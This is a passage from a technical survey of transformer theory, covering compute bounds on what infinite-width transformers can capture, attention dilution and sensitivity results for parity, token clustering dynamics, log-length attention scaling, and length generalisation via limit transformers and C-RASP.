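Davidovich and Ringel measure how much computation a task needs with a class they call efficient polynomial-time heuristic schemes, or EPTHS. Worst-case running time would be the wrong measure, since capture allows a fraction δ of wrong answers. A task, together with a distribution of inputs, belongs to this class with exponent k if, for every δ, some program answers correctly on all but a fraction δ of the inputs of size T, in time at most a constant times T^k. The constant may increase as δ gets smaller, but the exponent may not. A task can therefore belong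 to the class even if some rare inputs are extremely hard.

In their shortest-path task, for example, the input is T random points in a cube, with an edge between any two points within a distance r of each other. The task is to find the smallest number of steps from one given point to another. Breadth-first search visits the neighbors of the starting point, then their neighbors, and so on until it reaches the target, handling each point and edge at most once. If r is just large enough to connect the graph, there are about T log T edges, so the search takes about T log T operations. For any ε > 0, this is less than T^(1+ε) when T is large, so the task belongs to the class with exponent 1 + ε.

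### From a kernel to a running time

The argument turns the trained infinite network into a program and counts its operations:

1. In the lazy limit, the prediction for an input X is Σᵢ cᵢ K(X, Xᵢ), a sum over the P training examples. If the transformer has captured the task, this sum is close to the right answer on nearly all inputs, and P grows only like log T.
2. A program can estimate each kernel value by simulating random attention heads, at a cost of about T³ operations per simulated head.
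3. With M simulated heads per kernel value, the error of the whole sum is about √(P/M), regardless of T. To keep this error small, M has to grow in proportion to P.
4. The total cost is therefore about P × M × T³, or T³ log² T, which is below T^(3+ε).

The estimated kernel predictor is thus a heuristic scheme with exponent 3 + ε for every captured task. An infinitely wide transformer in the lazy limit therefore cannot capture a task that has no scheme this fast.

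The second step depends on the covariance formula that Hron and colleagues found for attention scores. One head has T² correlated scores, and the usual way to draw that many correlated Gaussians would take about T⁶ operations. But the covariance factorises into two copies of the T × T matrix of token covariances. If L is a triangular matrix with LLᵀ equal to that matrix, and U is a T × T matrix of independent Gaussians, then LULᵀ has the right distribution. Computing it requires only products of T × T matrices, which take T³ operations. Drawing the scores for the second input, given those for the first, takes about the same number.

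The third step works because softmax weights sum to one. Each simulated head contributes a weighted average of the entries in the incoming kernel, and layer normalisation keeps these entries bounded. A longer input has more entries, but their average is no more variable.

Rounding removes the small remaining errors if the possible answers are far enough apart. For example, path lengths are whole numbers, so rounding gives the exact length when the total error is below 1/2. Capture requires the kernel predictor to be within 1/3 of the right length, and the program simulates enough heads to keep the error it adds below 1/6, so the total stays below 1/2.

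Davidovich and Ringel also assume that the coefficients cᵢ stay bounded as T grows. Positive label noise σ² guarantees this. Without it, the coefficients can become very large if the kernel hardly distinguishes the training inputs, which can happen when attention averages over a very long context.

### The quadratic bound

Simulating heads to estimate a kernel is a wasteful way to make a prediction. One could instead run a finite trained transformer wide enough to agree closely with the infinite one. A forward pass takes about T² operations for a given width and number of heads, so the total computation depends on how quickly the width and number of heads must grow with T to maintain that agreement.

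Davidovich and Ringel assume that the gap between the two networks shrinks like P^γ/N, where N is the width and number of heads together and the exponent γ does not depend on T. Since P grows like log T, N needs to grow only like a power of log T. The compute for a forward pass therefore scales as T² times a power of log T, which improves the bound to T^(2+ε).

Davidovich and Ringel support this assumption with a calculation for networks trained by gradient descent with added noise and weight decay. They expand the average prediction in powers of 1/N and show that the first correction grows no faster than P⁵, whatever the context length. This is enough for a statement about exponents, but it is of little use for networks of practical size, since P⁵ is 10¹⁵ with 1,000 training examples. They acknowledge that little is known about how well such estimates hold when test inputs are very different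 from the training inputs, and here the test inputs can be much longer.

For feature learning the argument is less complete. Davidovich and Ringel treat a feature-learning network as a lazy one whose weight covariance training has adapted to the data. If this covariance stays bounded as T grows, estimating the kernel takes no more computation than before and the T^(3+ε) bound still applies. The T^(2+ε) bound also requires finite feature-learning networks to converge at a similar rate, which is an assumption. Their calculation does not cover mean-field scaling, where the infinite network is no longer Gaussian. Vaintrob and Hänni proved that a small network can replace an infinitely wide feature-learning one, but only for fully connected networks and with a width polynomial in T. A transformer that wide could take far more than T² operations to run.

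### Experiments on six tasks

Davidovich and Ringel tested whether finite transformers capture six tasks. The costs in the table are those of good known algorithms.

| Task | Cost | Layers | Captured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | T | 2 | Yes |
| Sorting | T log T | 2 | Yes |
| Matching a 3-token string | T | 3 | On average |
| Shortest path | T log T | 4 and 40 | No |
| Minimum cut | T² log T | 4 and 40 | No |
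| Context-free parsing | about T^2.37 | 12 | No |

In the induction task, the last token of a random sequence also occurs once in the first half, and the transformer has to output the token that followed it there. In string matching, the transformer decides whether a three-letter pattern occurs in a random string. Some strings without the pattern contain two of its three letters in the right places. In the parsing task, it decides whether a fixed grammar can generate a given string. Davidovich and Ringel made the wrong strings hard to spot by replacing a phrase in a correct string with another of the same length that was well formed but of the wrong type for its place.

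In the two graph tasks, the tokens are random points and the transformer outputs a number. In the shortest-path task, the number is the length of the shortest path. In the minimum-cut task, it is the smallest number of connections whose removal separates the source from the target.

In the experiments on induction, sorting, string matching and parsing, the inputs grew in stages, usually by 20% at a time. The measure was the total number of examples needed to restore accuracy across all the stages. The induction experiment went from 50 to 10,000 tokens, which takes about 29 stages at 20% each. Capture means that each stage needs roughly the same number of examples.

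Logarithmic growth is difficult to confirm over this range. If the number of examples needed grew like T^0.1 instead, 43% of the increase between 50 and 10,000 tokens would occur by about 700 tokens, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. Logarithmic growth would give 50%. A difference of this size is hard to see in an average over five runs, yet T^0.1 would fail the criterion for large enough T.

Another weakness of the sorting result is that a network may have been able to pass the test without sorting. The numbers came from a fixed range of 100, 200 or 300 values, and the threshold for passing was an error rate of 5% per token. In a sorted list of 2,000 numbers with only 100 possible values, at least 95% of the entries equal the entry before them. If the test supplied the correct preceding tokens, as training did, a network that repeated the last token would pass at this length.

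### Whether cost explains the failures

The three tasks that transformers capture all take little compute, as the theory requires. But the bound only rules tasks out, so a task that takes little compute may still not be captured. Shortest path takes far less compute than either bound allows, and minimum cut is just within T^(2+ε), so their failures need another explanation.

Other theories of transformers have the same limitation. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) compared the predictions of seven theories, none based on infinite width, with the performance of small trained transformers and large language models. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy, and no theory accounted for all the results. Altabaa et al. conclude that upper bounds alone do not fully account for which tasks we should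 expect transformers to solve.

Parsing is the only failure that computational cost might explain, but the T^(3+ε) bound does not rule parsing out. The T^(2+ε) bound, which relies on an assumption about convergence, rules it out only if no program can parse nearly all of these strings in about T² steps. The T^2.37 figure comes from the fastest known methods for the worst case, and strings from one particular grammar could be easier to parse.

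The number of layers might explain the parsing result instead. Davidovich and Ringel designed the grammar so that phrases nest to an average depth proportional to √T. At 400 tokens this is on the order of 20 levels, while the transformer has 12 layers. A theory can correctly predict a failure and still be wrong about its cause. Altabaa and colleagues found a clear case of this with parity. According to several theories, transformers cannot express parity, but the trained transformers failed to fit even their training data, which suggests a problem with optimisation.

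The graph results have several possible explanations. Davidovich and Ringel trained these networks on the whole range of sizes at once, rather than on gradually longer inputs. Larger graphs also fit more points into the same cube, so the distance r has to shrink to keep the graph near the threshold where it becomes connected, and the network has to distinguish smaller distances. Finally, the straight-line distance between source and target gives a rough estimate of the path length, so a network can reduce its error considerably by learning this estimate, without learning to search.

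Going from 4 to 40 layers did not produce capture on either graph task. This doesn't rule out that training can find a search procedure, and *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) claims to prove that it can and that depth gives an exponential benefit.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose measuring a task's difficulty by its globality degree. This is roughly the number of tokens a learner has to consider together, in addition to the overall token counts, to get usable information about the answer. They argue that transformers cannot efficiently learn tasks with a high globality degree from scratch. Such a task can still be quick to compute. For example, the parity of 50 fixed tokens out of 100 takes only 49 multiplications, but any 49 of the 50 tokens are uncorrelated with the answer, and gradient descent would probably never learn it.

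### What infinite width adds

A finite transformer with fixed width, depth and number of heads performs on the order of T² operations in a forward pass, and no training can make it carry out a computation that needs more. The T^(2+ε) bound for infinite transformers is almost the same, so it may seem to add nothing.

The bound on capture also shows that making the network wider as inputs get longer would not help. A wide enough network could, for example, store the answer to every possible input of size T in its feed-forward layers, though its forward pass would require an enormous amount of computation. Expressivity cannot rule this out, because an infinitely wide transformer can compute practically anything. But the bound shows that a network trained on about log T examples doesn't use this capacity, and that its predictions remain close to something a program could compute with much less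 computation.

This is a statement about inductive bias, but most of the argument is not specific to transformers. It works for any kernel that takes little compute to evaluate, because summing a few such evaluations also takes little compute. The architecture affects the argument through the compute needed for each kernel value. Davidovich and Ringel point out that for a fully connected network, this is essentially one dot product between the two inputs, or about T operations. By the same argument, an infinitely wide, lazy fully connected network could capture only tasks with exponent 1 + ε. Attention raises the limit because its kernel compares every token of one input with every token of the other.

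The bound also doesn't rank the tasks below it. A task that requires T² computation could be easier to capture than one that requires T. Describing the result as a preference for tasks that need little computation therefore slightly overstates it, since Davidovich and Ringel derive only a cutoff. They conjecture that most of the kernel's weight lies on fairly simple functions that ignore token order and depend on few tokens. If so, the kernel would favor some functions that need little computation over others, which might explain more of the failures.

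### More data, more layers and intermediate steps

The T^(3+ε) bound depends on the restriction to log T examples. The estimated predictor takes about P²T³ compute, where P is the number of examples, so if P grew in proportion to T, the bound would be T⁵. A transformer that needed this much data would not have captured the task, but it could still be accurate at every length its developers care about. Language models train on far more text than the criterion allows, and developers who want longer contexts have no particular reason to limit the additional data to a logarithmic amount.

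The proof also keeps the depth fixed. Simulated heads introduce a small error in every layer, and the next layer can amplify it. If we scale the kernel entries to be at most 1, Davidovich and Ringel's bound allows each attention layer to multiply a small error by up to 21. To compensate, each layer multiplies the number of simulated heads the program needs by up to 21² = 441. For 40 layers, the combined factor exceeds 10¹⁰⁰. This factor does not depend on T, so it leaves the exponent in the theorem unchanged, but it makes the running-time bound too large to rule out anything at any length we could test.

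If depth grows with the input, even the exponent changes. With log₂ T layers, the factor for the simulated heads becomes 441^(log₂ T), or about T^8.8, and the bound rises from about T³ to about T^12. This is a worst-case estimate, and the true amplification may be much smaller. But the existing proof gives no reason to expect a strict limit on transformers whose depth increases with T.

Even slow growth in depth may make a large difference. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) studies transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly to evaluate Boolean formulas. The number of repetitions grows roughly logarithmically with input length, and the paper reports perfect generalisation to longer formulas. This is consistent with the bound on total computation, because a conventional program can evaluate such a formula in time proportional to its length. The result suggests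 that for some tasks the number of consecutive steps is a tighter constraint than the total number of operations.

Chain of thought relaxes both constraints, because the model writes out intermediate tokens and runs a new forward pass for each one. Even if a pass over n tokens takes only on the order of n² operations, writing T intermediate tokens after an input of length T takes on the order of T³ operations in total, and writing T² intermediate tokens can take on the order of T⁶. Altabaa and colleagues note that a transformer can simulate any computation if it can generate enough intermediate tokens. Davidovich and Ringel's bound limits each pass but not the number of passes, so it does not limit what a reasoning model can compute in total.

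It is not yet known whether training would find useful intermediate steps. Abbe and colleagues propose an "inductive scratchpad", in which each intermediate state follows from the previous one, for learning tasks with a high globality degree. Davidovich and Ringel leave deeper and recurrent networks to later work, including whether supervised or reinforcement learning can produce faithful algorithms in them. For lazy networks, they expect the answer to depend on the kernel's limit as layers are added. This limit is well understood for fully connected networks but much less so for transformers.

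## Attention averaged over a very long context

The limits so far let the network grow, usually at a fixed context length. We can instead fix the network and its weights and let the context length T grow. Softmax weights sum to one, so each additional token takes some weight from the others, and the network gradually loses its ability to respond to any single token.

### How attention weights dilute

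Suppose that one token's score exceeds the scores of the other T − 1 tokens by g, and that the others all have equal scores. The softmax then gives it the weight

e^g / (e^g + T − 1).

For g = 5, e^g is about 148. The token gets a weight of 0.60 among 100 tokens, but only about 0.015 among 10,000.

To keep half of the weight, the token needs a gap of log(T − 1). This is 4.6 for 100 tokens, 9.2 for 10,000 and 13.8 for a million. The required gap grows slowly, but a network with fixed weights cannot produce it for every T if the token vectors have bounded length. In that case, no score can exceed some number A in absolute value, so no gap can exceed 2A.

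### The influence of one token

Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, extended this argument from one head to a whole transformer. He proved that changing one input token, other than the last, changes the final token's output vector by at most a constant divided by T. The constant depends on the weights and on the numbers of heads and layers. The proof follows the change upwards through the network:

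1. At the changed position, the vector can change by a fixed amount in every layer, because the residual connection carries the change upwards.
2. Every other token gives that position a weight of at most about e^(2A)/T, so its own vector changes by an amount of order 1/T.
3. In later layers, each token also picks up the small changes in all the others. Attention averages these changes instead of adding them, so the result is still of order 1/T.

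The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and bounded weights. It also assumes that the operations applied to each token separately cannot magnify small differences by more than a fixed factor. Layer normalisation violates this assumption if it divides by the exact standard deviation, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. In practice, developers add a small constant ε to the variance. This restores the assumption, but with ε = 10⁻⁵ each normalisation can still magnify differences by a factor of about 316.

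The bound is a problem for full parity, which asks whether the number of ones in the whole string is odd or even. Flipping any bit reverses the correct answer but changes the output by only about 1/T. Hahn concluded that a transformer's cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, must approach chance level on long strings. This limits the network's confidence more than its accuracy. A network that always gave the correct answer a probability of 0.5001 would have perfect accuracy, but its cross-entropy would be close to chance level.

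The same bound applies to FIRST (output the first symbol), which transformers do learn, so a small influence per token is a poor predictor of what they can learn.

### A transformer that computes parity

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer by hand that computes full parity at every input length. It has two layers, two heads per layer and a width of 9. An extra token at position 0 collects the answer. If k is the number of ones, the network works as follows:

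1. A head in the first layer attends equally to all tokens, which gives k/T.
2. The positional encoding of position i contains the number i/T. A feed-forward network compares it with k/T and writes 1/T at position k and zero everywhere else.
3. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and the other favours even positions. The difference between their outputs is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

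For even T, this difference is ±2 tanh(c)/T², where c sets how strongly each head favours its positions. With T = 100 and c = 1, the network gives the correct answer a probability of about 0.50004. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it made no errors. They also showed that layer normalisation with ε = 0 can magnify the difference enough to make the loss arbitrarily small.

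The positional encoding i/T is unusual because it depends on the length of the whole input. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) gives a four-layer construction that needs neither length-dependent encodings nor layer normalisation, and *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives one with three layers. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* also proves that a single layer is not enough.

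A small transformer can thus express full parity, but training does not find the solution. Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads and the same positional encodings as their construction, and none learned parity. Many other settings also failed.

The weight that multiplies k/T in the construction shows why the solution is hard to find. Its correct value is 1. If it is 1.02 and the string contains 50 ones, the network marks position 51 instead of 50 and gives the wrong answer. With 500 ones, a value of 1.002 causes the same error. When Chiang and Cholak varied this weight, the loss oscillated so rapidly that gradient descent would have little chance of finding the right value.

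### Sensitive functions need precise weights

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that every transformer that computes full parity is fragile in this way. Their argument uses average sensitivity, the number of tokens in a string whose flip would change the output, averaged over all strings of length T. Average sensitivity is T for full parity and 1 for FIRST. For majority, which tests whether ones outnumber zeros, it is of order √T (about 8 for T = 101), because a flip changes the output only when the count is nearly tied.

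The symmetry argument of Lavie and colleagues gives a different ranking, in which FIRST gets harder to learn as T grows but full parity does not necessarily get harder.

Hahn and Rofin first show what a sensitive transformer needs. Let s be its average sensitivity, and let B be the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which layer normalisation magnifies a vector. Then

C · E[B²] ≥ s / √(T log T) − H/T,

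where E is the average over strings, and the constant C grows exponentially with the size of the query and key weights. For full parity, the right-hand side grows almost like √T. Longer inputs therefore require larger weights, more magnification or both. For FIRST and majority, the right-hand side stays bounded.

A network that relies on strong magnification is fragile, because small changes to its weights change how much it magnifies. To measure this, Hahn and Rofin move all the weights except the positional encodings by a total distance ρ in a random direction. They define sharpness as the average squared change in the output. For a network with outputs of +1 and −1 whose width d is more than 12 times its depth D, they prove that

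lim_{ρ→0} lim inf_{T→∞} sharpness ≥ lim inf_{T→∞} s/T − D e^(−Ω(d)).

The last term is negligible in a wide network. For full parity, s/T is 1, so the sharpness is at least about 1. The sharpness would be exactly 1 if the perturbation reduced the network's output to zero on every string.

The order of the limits matters. The theorem takes T to infinity first, so even a tiny perturbation destroys parity at some length, but the theorem doesn't give that length. For a fixed T, a small enough perturbation is harmless. The bound is zero for every function whose sensitivity grows more slowly than T. This avoids the wrong prediction about FIRST in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, but it means the bound can't rank FIRST, majority and many other functions against one another.

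The argument from sharpness to inductive bias also assumes that gradient descent tends to end in flat regions of the loss. Hahn and Rofin cite earlier work for this assumption but do not prove it for transformers. Their theorem covers only transformers without a causal mask.

### Parity in trained transformers

Hahn and Rofin tested the theory on transformers trained on parity, majority, FIRST and the mean of the tokens, with input lengths from 4 to 30. For parity, sharpness increased steadily with length. For the other three functions, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly increased. They discarded runs that failed to fit the function, so the experiment measures how sharp the successful solutions are, not how often training succeeds. In 39 successful runs on parity at length 25, sharpness rose abruptly just as the loss fell to zero.

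Hahn and Rofin also tested how transformers generalize to strings they have not seen. They chose random functions of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. Over all the strings, the transformers' answers had lower average sensitivity than the original functions, and the difference was larger when there were fewer training strings. Hahn and Rofin then trained new transformers on all 1,024 strings, using either the original functions or the first transformers' answers as labels. The solutions for the transformers' answers were less sharp, as the theory predicts, although 10 bits is far from infinite T.

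Writing out intermediate results removes the difficulty. If a transformer writes the parity of the first token, then of the first two, and so on, each answer depends only on the previous answer and one new token. The sensitivity of each step is therefore at most 2, whatever the input length. In Hahn and Rofin's experiment, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

A function with low sensitivity can still be hard to learn. Altabaa and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on nine types of task to which the sensitivity theory applies, with input sizes from 8 to 256. Under the theory, only full parity counts as hard, and the transformers failed to learn it. They learned five of the other eight types, but failed on binary addition and on two tasks that combine the values found at several listed positions.

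### Tests of the low-sensitivity bias

Much of the evidence for a low-sensitivity bias comes from *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022), which compares transformers with LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network. The paper divides average sensitivity by the input length T, so a random Boolean function scores about 1/2.

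Bhattamishra and colleagues first tested untrained networks. When they drew every weight uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers mostly computed functions of very low sensitivity, much lower than that of the LSTMs' functions. With the smaller weights normally used to start training, both kinds of network had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was only somewhat lower. To link this bias in random networks to what trained networks learn, the researchers rely on a finding by Mingard and colleagues that, in other architectures, training reaches each function that fits the data about as often as random sampling would.

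They also trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels. No rule connects these strings to their labels, so how a network labels other strings reflects its own bias. Sensitivity increased during training in both, but among networks that fitted all the labels, transformers ended with lower sensitivity than LSTMs.

The third set of experiments used functions that depend on only a few tokens, with some training labels wrong. In one, the label depended on five of 50 tokens, and 10% of the training labels were wrong. The transformers learned the correct function on all ten datasets, while the LSTMs fitted the wrong labels and struggled to exceed 75% accuracy on new strings. The LSTMs did learn the full parity of 40 bits, which the transformers struggled to learn.

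Bhattamishra and colleagues warn that the low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain why transformers succeed on functions of few tokens. They also found that transformers and LSTMs did about equally well when the strings varied in length, and that the trained transformers were no less sensitive than the LSTMs on two datasets of film reviews. The difference between the architectures is therefore well supported for bit strings of fixed length, but not for real text.

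According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues extended the study of sensitivity beyond Boolean functions and found that lower sensitivity goes with better robustness and flatter minima. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) replaces average sensitivity with a measure of how much the output changes when noise perturbs the whole input. Rewarding stability during training made models generalise in about 35% less time on synthetic tasks and 75% less time on next-token prediction.

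The bias towards low-sensitivity functions can also hurt learning. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies training sets with errors in the input bits. LSTMs generally failed on such data, while transformers learned some functions but not others. The paper attributes the transformers' failures to this bias and argues that a model biased towards high sensitivity might in principle learn the functions they failed to learn.

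### Tokens as a probability distribution

In a transformer without positional encodings or a causal mask, duplicating every input token leaves each attention average unchanged, because the weighted sum and the softmax denominator both double. The network can therefore use only the proportion of each kind of token in the input. It gives the same output for (1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0), so it cannot compute full parity, which is odd for the first sequence and even for the second.

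For very long inputs, we can therefore replace the list of tokens with a probability distribution μ over token vectors, which can include an encoding of each token's relative position. Each of the T tokens carries probability 1/T, which goes to zero as T grows. The mean of the tokens is still defined in this limit, and so is the majority unless the vote is tied. The parity of all the tokens is not defined, because 500,000 and 500,001 ones in a million tokens give almost the same distribution but opposite parity.

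Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet study how attention moves the tokens in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers* (2023). Their basic model has attention and normalisation but no feed-forward layers, and every layer has the same weights. Layers form a continuum indexed by a time t, and normalisation keeps every token vector at length 1. If the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, a token x moves with the velocity

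v(x) = P_x [ ∫ e^(β x·y) y dμ(y) / ∫ e^(β x·y) dμ(y) ].

The fraction is the average of all tokens under softmax attention from x. P_x removes the part that points along x, so that the token stays on the unit sphere. The number β, the inverse temperature, multiplies the scores, and a larger β makes attention more selective. As the tokens move, their distribution changes according to

∂μ/∂t + ∇·(μ v) = 0,

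which states that tokens move without appearing or disappearing. For a finite number of tokens, sums replace the integrals.

In this model, each token moves towards an average of the tokens most similar to it. For d ≥ 3, the tokens converge to a single point at any temperature, except from exceptional starting arrangements. This is called rank collapse, because the matrix of token vectors has rank one when the vectors are all equal. Later layers can then no longer distinguish the tokens.

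Geshkovski and colleagues also prove that the tokens approach a single point exponentially fast if d is at least T. This condition fails in the long-context limit, where d stays fixed. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (2025) works directly with a continuous density of tokens instead.

### Long-lived partial clusters

A real transformer has a finite number of layers, so it matters how long the tokens take to merge. For two tokens separated by an angle θ, the equation of motion reduces to

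dθ/dt = −2 sin θ / (1 + e^(β(1 − cos θ))).

For β = 1, the angle between the tokens shrinks from 90° to 45° in about 1.3 units of time. For β = 10, this takes about 1,100 units, because each token attends almost entirely to itself. If one layer corresponds to one unit of time or less, a 100-layer transformer with β = 10 would end long before the tokens merged.

Nearby tokens can still gather quickly. Suppose that many tokens are spread almost evenly around a circle, and their density has a slight ripple with k peaks. To a first approximation, the ripple grows at the rate

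k² I_k(β) / (β I_0(β)),

where I_k is the modified Bessel function of order k. For β = 1, the ripple with one peak grows fastest. For β = 10, the fastest has four peaks and grows by a factor of about two per unit of time. Four clusters would then form about 90° apart and remain separate for a long time. *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models* (2024) analyses such long-lived clusters for continuous distributions of tokens.

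These partial clusters could be useful, since they would let a network sort many tokens into a few groups. But the equations take the weights as given, and other weights can push tokens apart. For example, if the value matrix is minus the identity, tokens move away from their attention-weighted averages. Trained transformers also have different weights in each layer, and their feed-forward networks can separate tokens again.

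Clustering results therefore mostly show what is easy or hard to represent with particular weights. They do not determine which function training selects, and neither does the convergence theorem of Barboni and colleagues.

### Attention that sharpens with length

Developers can counteract dilution by multiplying the attention scores by a factor β that grows with T. If the relevant token's original score is 1 and every other token's is 0, the relevant token's weight is e^β/(e^β + T − 1). The table compares a fixed β with three that depend on length.

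| Factor β | T = 100 | T = 10,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.015 | 0.00015 |
| ½ log T | 0.092 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 |
| log T | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 log T | 0.990 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 |

With β = log T, the token keeps half of the weight at every length. If β grows more slowly, the token's weight falls to zero, and if β grows faster, the other tokens lose all influence. The threshold depends on the gap between the scores, so a gap of 0.5 requires β = 2 log T.

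*Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) finds the same kind of transition in a simplified model of how tokens move through attention layers. All tokens collapse to a single direction if β is too small, and each token attends only to itself if β is too large. The transition occurs when β is of order log T. The paper presents this as a justification for the scaling in Qwen, a family of language models, and in YaRN, a method for extending a trained model's context length.

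*Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) analyses the attention weights of a single query over a random context of length T. Around the log T scale, attention can concentrate on a bounded number of tokens as T grows while still selecting them by content. A plain average or attention fixed on one token would lose one of these properties.

Chiang and Cholak showed that this scaling affects what a transformer learns. They trained transformers on FIRST with short strings and tested them on strings of length 1,000. After training at length 10, accuracy was hardly better than guessing. They explain this result with a simple head that favours the first position by a score gap c but also picks up the values at other positions. The head answers correctly on every string of length T only if c is greater than log(T − 1), which is 2.2 at length 10 and 6.9 at length 1,000, so short training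 strings never require the larger gap.

When Chiang and Cholak multiplied the scores by log T, the transformers classified the long strings perfectly after training at any of the lengths they tried, including 10. Transformers could already express FIRST at length 1,000 without the scaling, but the scaling allows the same weights to work on short and long strings, so fitting the short ones is more likely to give the right function on the long ones.

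The effect on English–Vietnamese translation was smaller. For models trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones, the scaling raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4. When training and test sentences had the same distribution of lengths, the scaling made no significant difference.

Sharper attention helps only if the relevant token has the highest score. Suppose its score is 1, while the scores of the irrelevant tokens vary randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Among a million irrelevant tokens, the highest score is typically also close to 1. Multiplying all scores by a larger β concentrates attention on the highest-scoring token, but doesn't make that token more likely to be the relevant one.

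Letting attention scores grow like log T also doesn't help with full parity, where every token is relevant. Hahn and Rofin point out that their theorem still applies if the scores in the first layer grow this way, so a transformer that computes parity on long inputs remains just as fragile.

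## Which tasks carry over to longer inputs

Multiplying attention scores by log T, as Chiang and Cholak did, counteracts dilution and can help a transformer handle longer inputs. But for most tasks this is not enough for length generalisation, which means giving correct outputs on inputs longer than any seen in training. Many functions agree on all short inputs but differ on longer ones, and the transformer must have learned the right one. Davidovich and Ringel's algorithmic capture is less strict than length generalisation because it allows some further training at each new length.

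In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) consider a sequence of transformers, each fitted to longer inputs than the one before, and ask for which tasks the sequence converges to a single algorithm in the limit.

### A transformer with unlimited context

Huang and colleagues study transformers with a causal mask and either no positional encodings or a learned vector for each position. With learned vectors, no single transformer can handle inputs of every length. If each encoding consists of d numbers with p bits each, there are at most 2^(pd) different encodings, so some positions must eventually share one. A sequence of transformers can get wider as the inputs get longer, but then their weight matrices have different sizes and cannot converge to a common limit.

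The solution is to describe each transformer by inner products, such as the dot product of one position's query with another position's key. The number of these products doesn't depend on the width. In the limiting object, which Huang and colleagues call a limit transformer, a function φ takes over the products between pairs of positions. The score that token i gives to an earlier token j is

q_i · k_j + φ(j, i).

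In a limit transformer, all weights and positional encodings have a fixed number of bits, the context length has no upper limit, and the softmax multiplies the scores by log T. Limit transformers are used for proofs and are not trained.

An arbitrary φ could make every token attend to the token halfway back to the start, and short inputs would not reveal what φ does at longer distances. The main theorem therefore restricts positional information in two ways:

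- **Periodic:** the positional encodings repeat after some number of positions Δ.
- **Local:** φ(j, i) depends only on the distance i − j, and is zero beyond some distance τ.

A head can then use position to attend to the previous token or to every second token, but not to find the middle of an arbitrarily long input.

### The idealised learner

For each context length T, the learner considers transformers that exactly reproduce the target function on all inputs of up to T/2 tokens. From these it picks one whose penalty is within 1/T of the lowest possible. The penalty adds up:

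- the number of layers and heads
- the bits of precision
- the largest rank of any value matrix
- the largest norms of the weights, embeddings and positional encodings
- the squared positional part of the attention score between position 1 and every other position, summed over all heads and layers.

The learner does not penalize width. The last term matters because tokens in an input of length T/2 are never more than T/2 apart, so a head could fit the data and still attend strongly at longer distances. The learner is also restricted to transformers whose positional products stay the same when the whole input shifts along the context.

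The theorem says that two statements are equivalent:

1. Some periodic and local limit transformer computes the target function at every input length.
2. The learner's penalty stays bounded as T grows, and beyond some length T₀, every transformer it picks is correct on all inputs up to its full context length T.

To see why the first implies the second, suppose such a limit transformer exists. Although the width of ordinary transformers must grow in proportion to T to imitate it, their penalty stays bounded, so the learner never needs a penalty above that bound. The distance term also bounds the range of positional attention, and together these two bounds leave only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length, so once the training inputs are long enough to rule out all the wrong ones, only correct algorithms remain.

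The factor of two between training and test lengths is not essential. For tasks that no periodic and local limit transformer can compute, Huang and colleagues prove only that the learner fails repeatedly for some schedule of training lengths, which may grow very slowly compared with T. So generalising from T/2 to T could still work for such a task.

Huang and colleagues choose a penalty that favors some functions over others, whereas in the kernel limits such a preference was a result of the calculation. Their theorem describes the consequences of the chosen preference for long inputs.

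### C-RASP

Applying the theorem requires knowing which tasks a limit transformer can compute. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Zhou and colleagues later proposed the RASP-L conjecture, that transformers tend to generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a simple program in RASP-L, a version of RASP that restricts the use of positions. Experiments supported the conjecture, but nobody had fully defined RASP-L, so it was hard to prove that a task had no RASP-L program.

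C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, is fully defined. At each position, a program can check the current symbol, count how many positions so far pass a test, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". Counting suits attention because averaging zeros and ones with equal weights gives the number of ones divided by the number of tokens. Huang and colleagues add periodic tests, such as whether a position is even, and local relations, such as whether one position comes just before another.

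Majority has a three-line program that counts the ones, counts the zeros and compares the two counts. FIRST is also easy, since the first position is the only one where the number of positions so far equals 1.

Huang and colleagues prove that a periodic and local limit transformer can carry out every program in this extended C-RASP, so the idealised learner generalises on all of these tasks if its training inputs are long enough. Transformers without positional encodings are enough for programs that use no positional operations. It is not known whether limit transformers can compute anything that C-RASP cannot.

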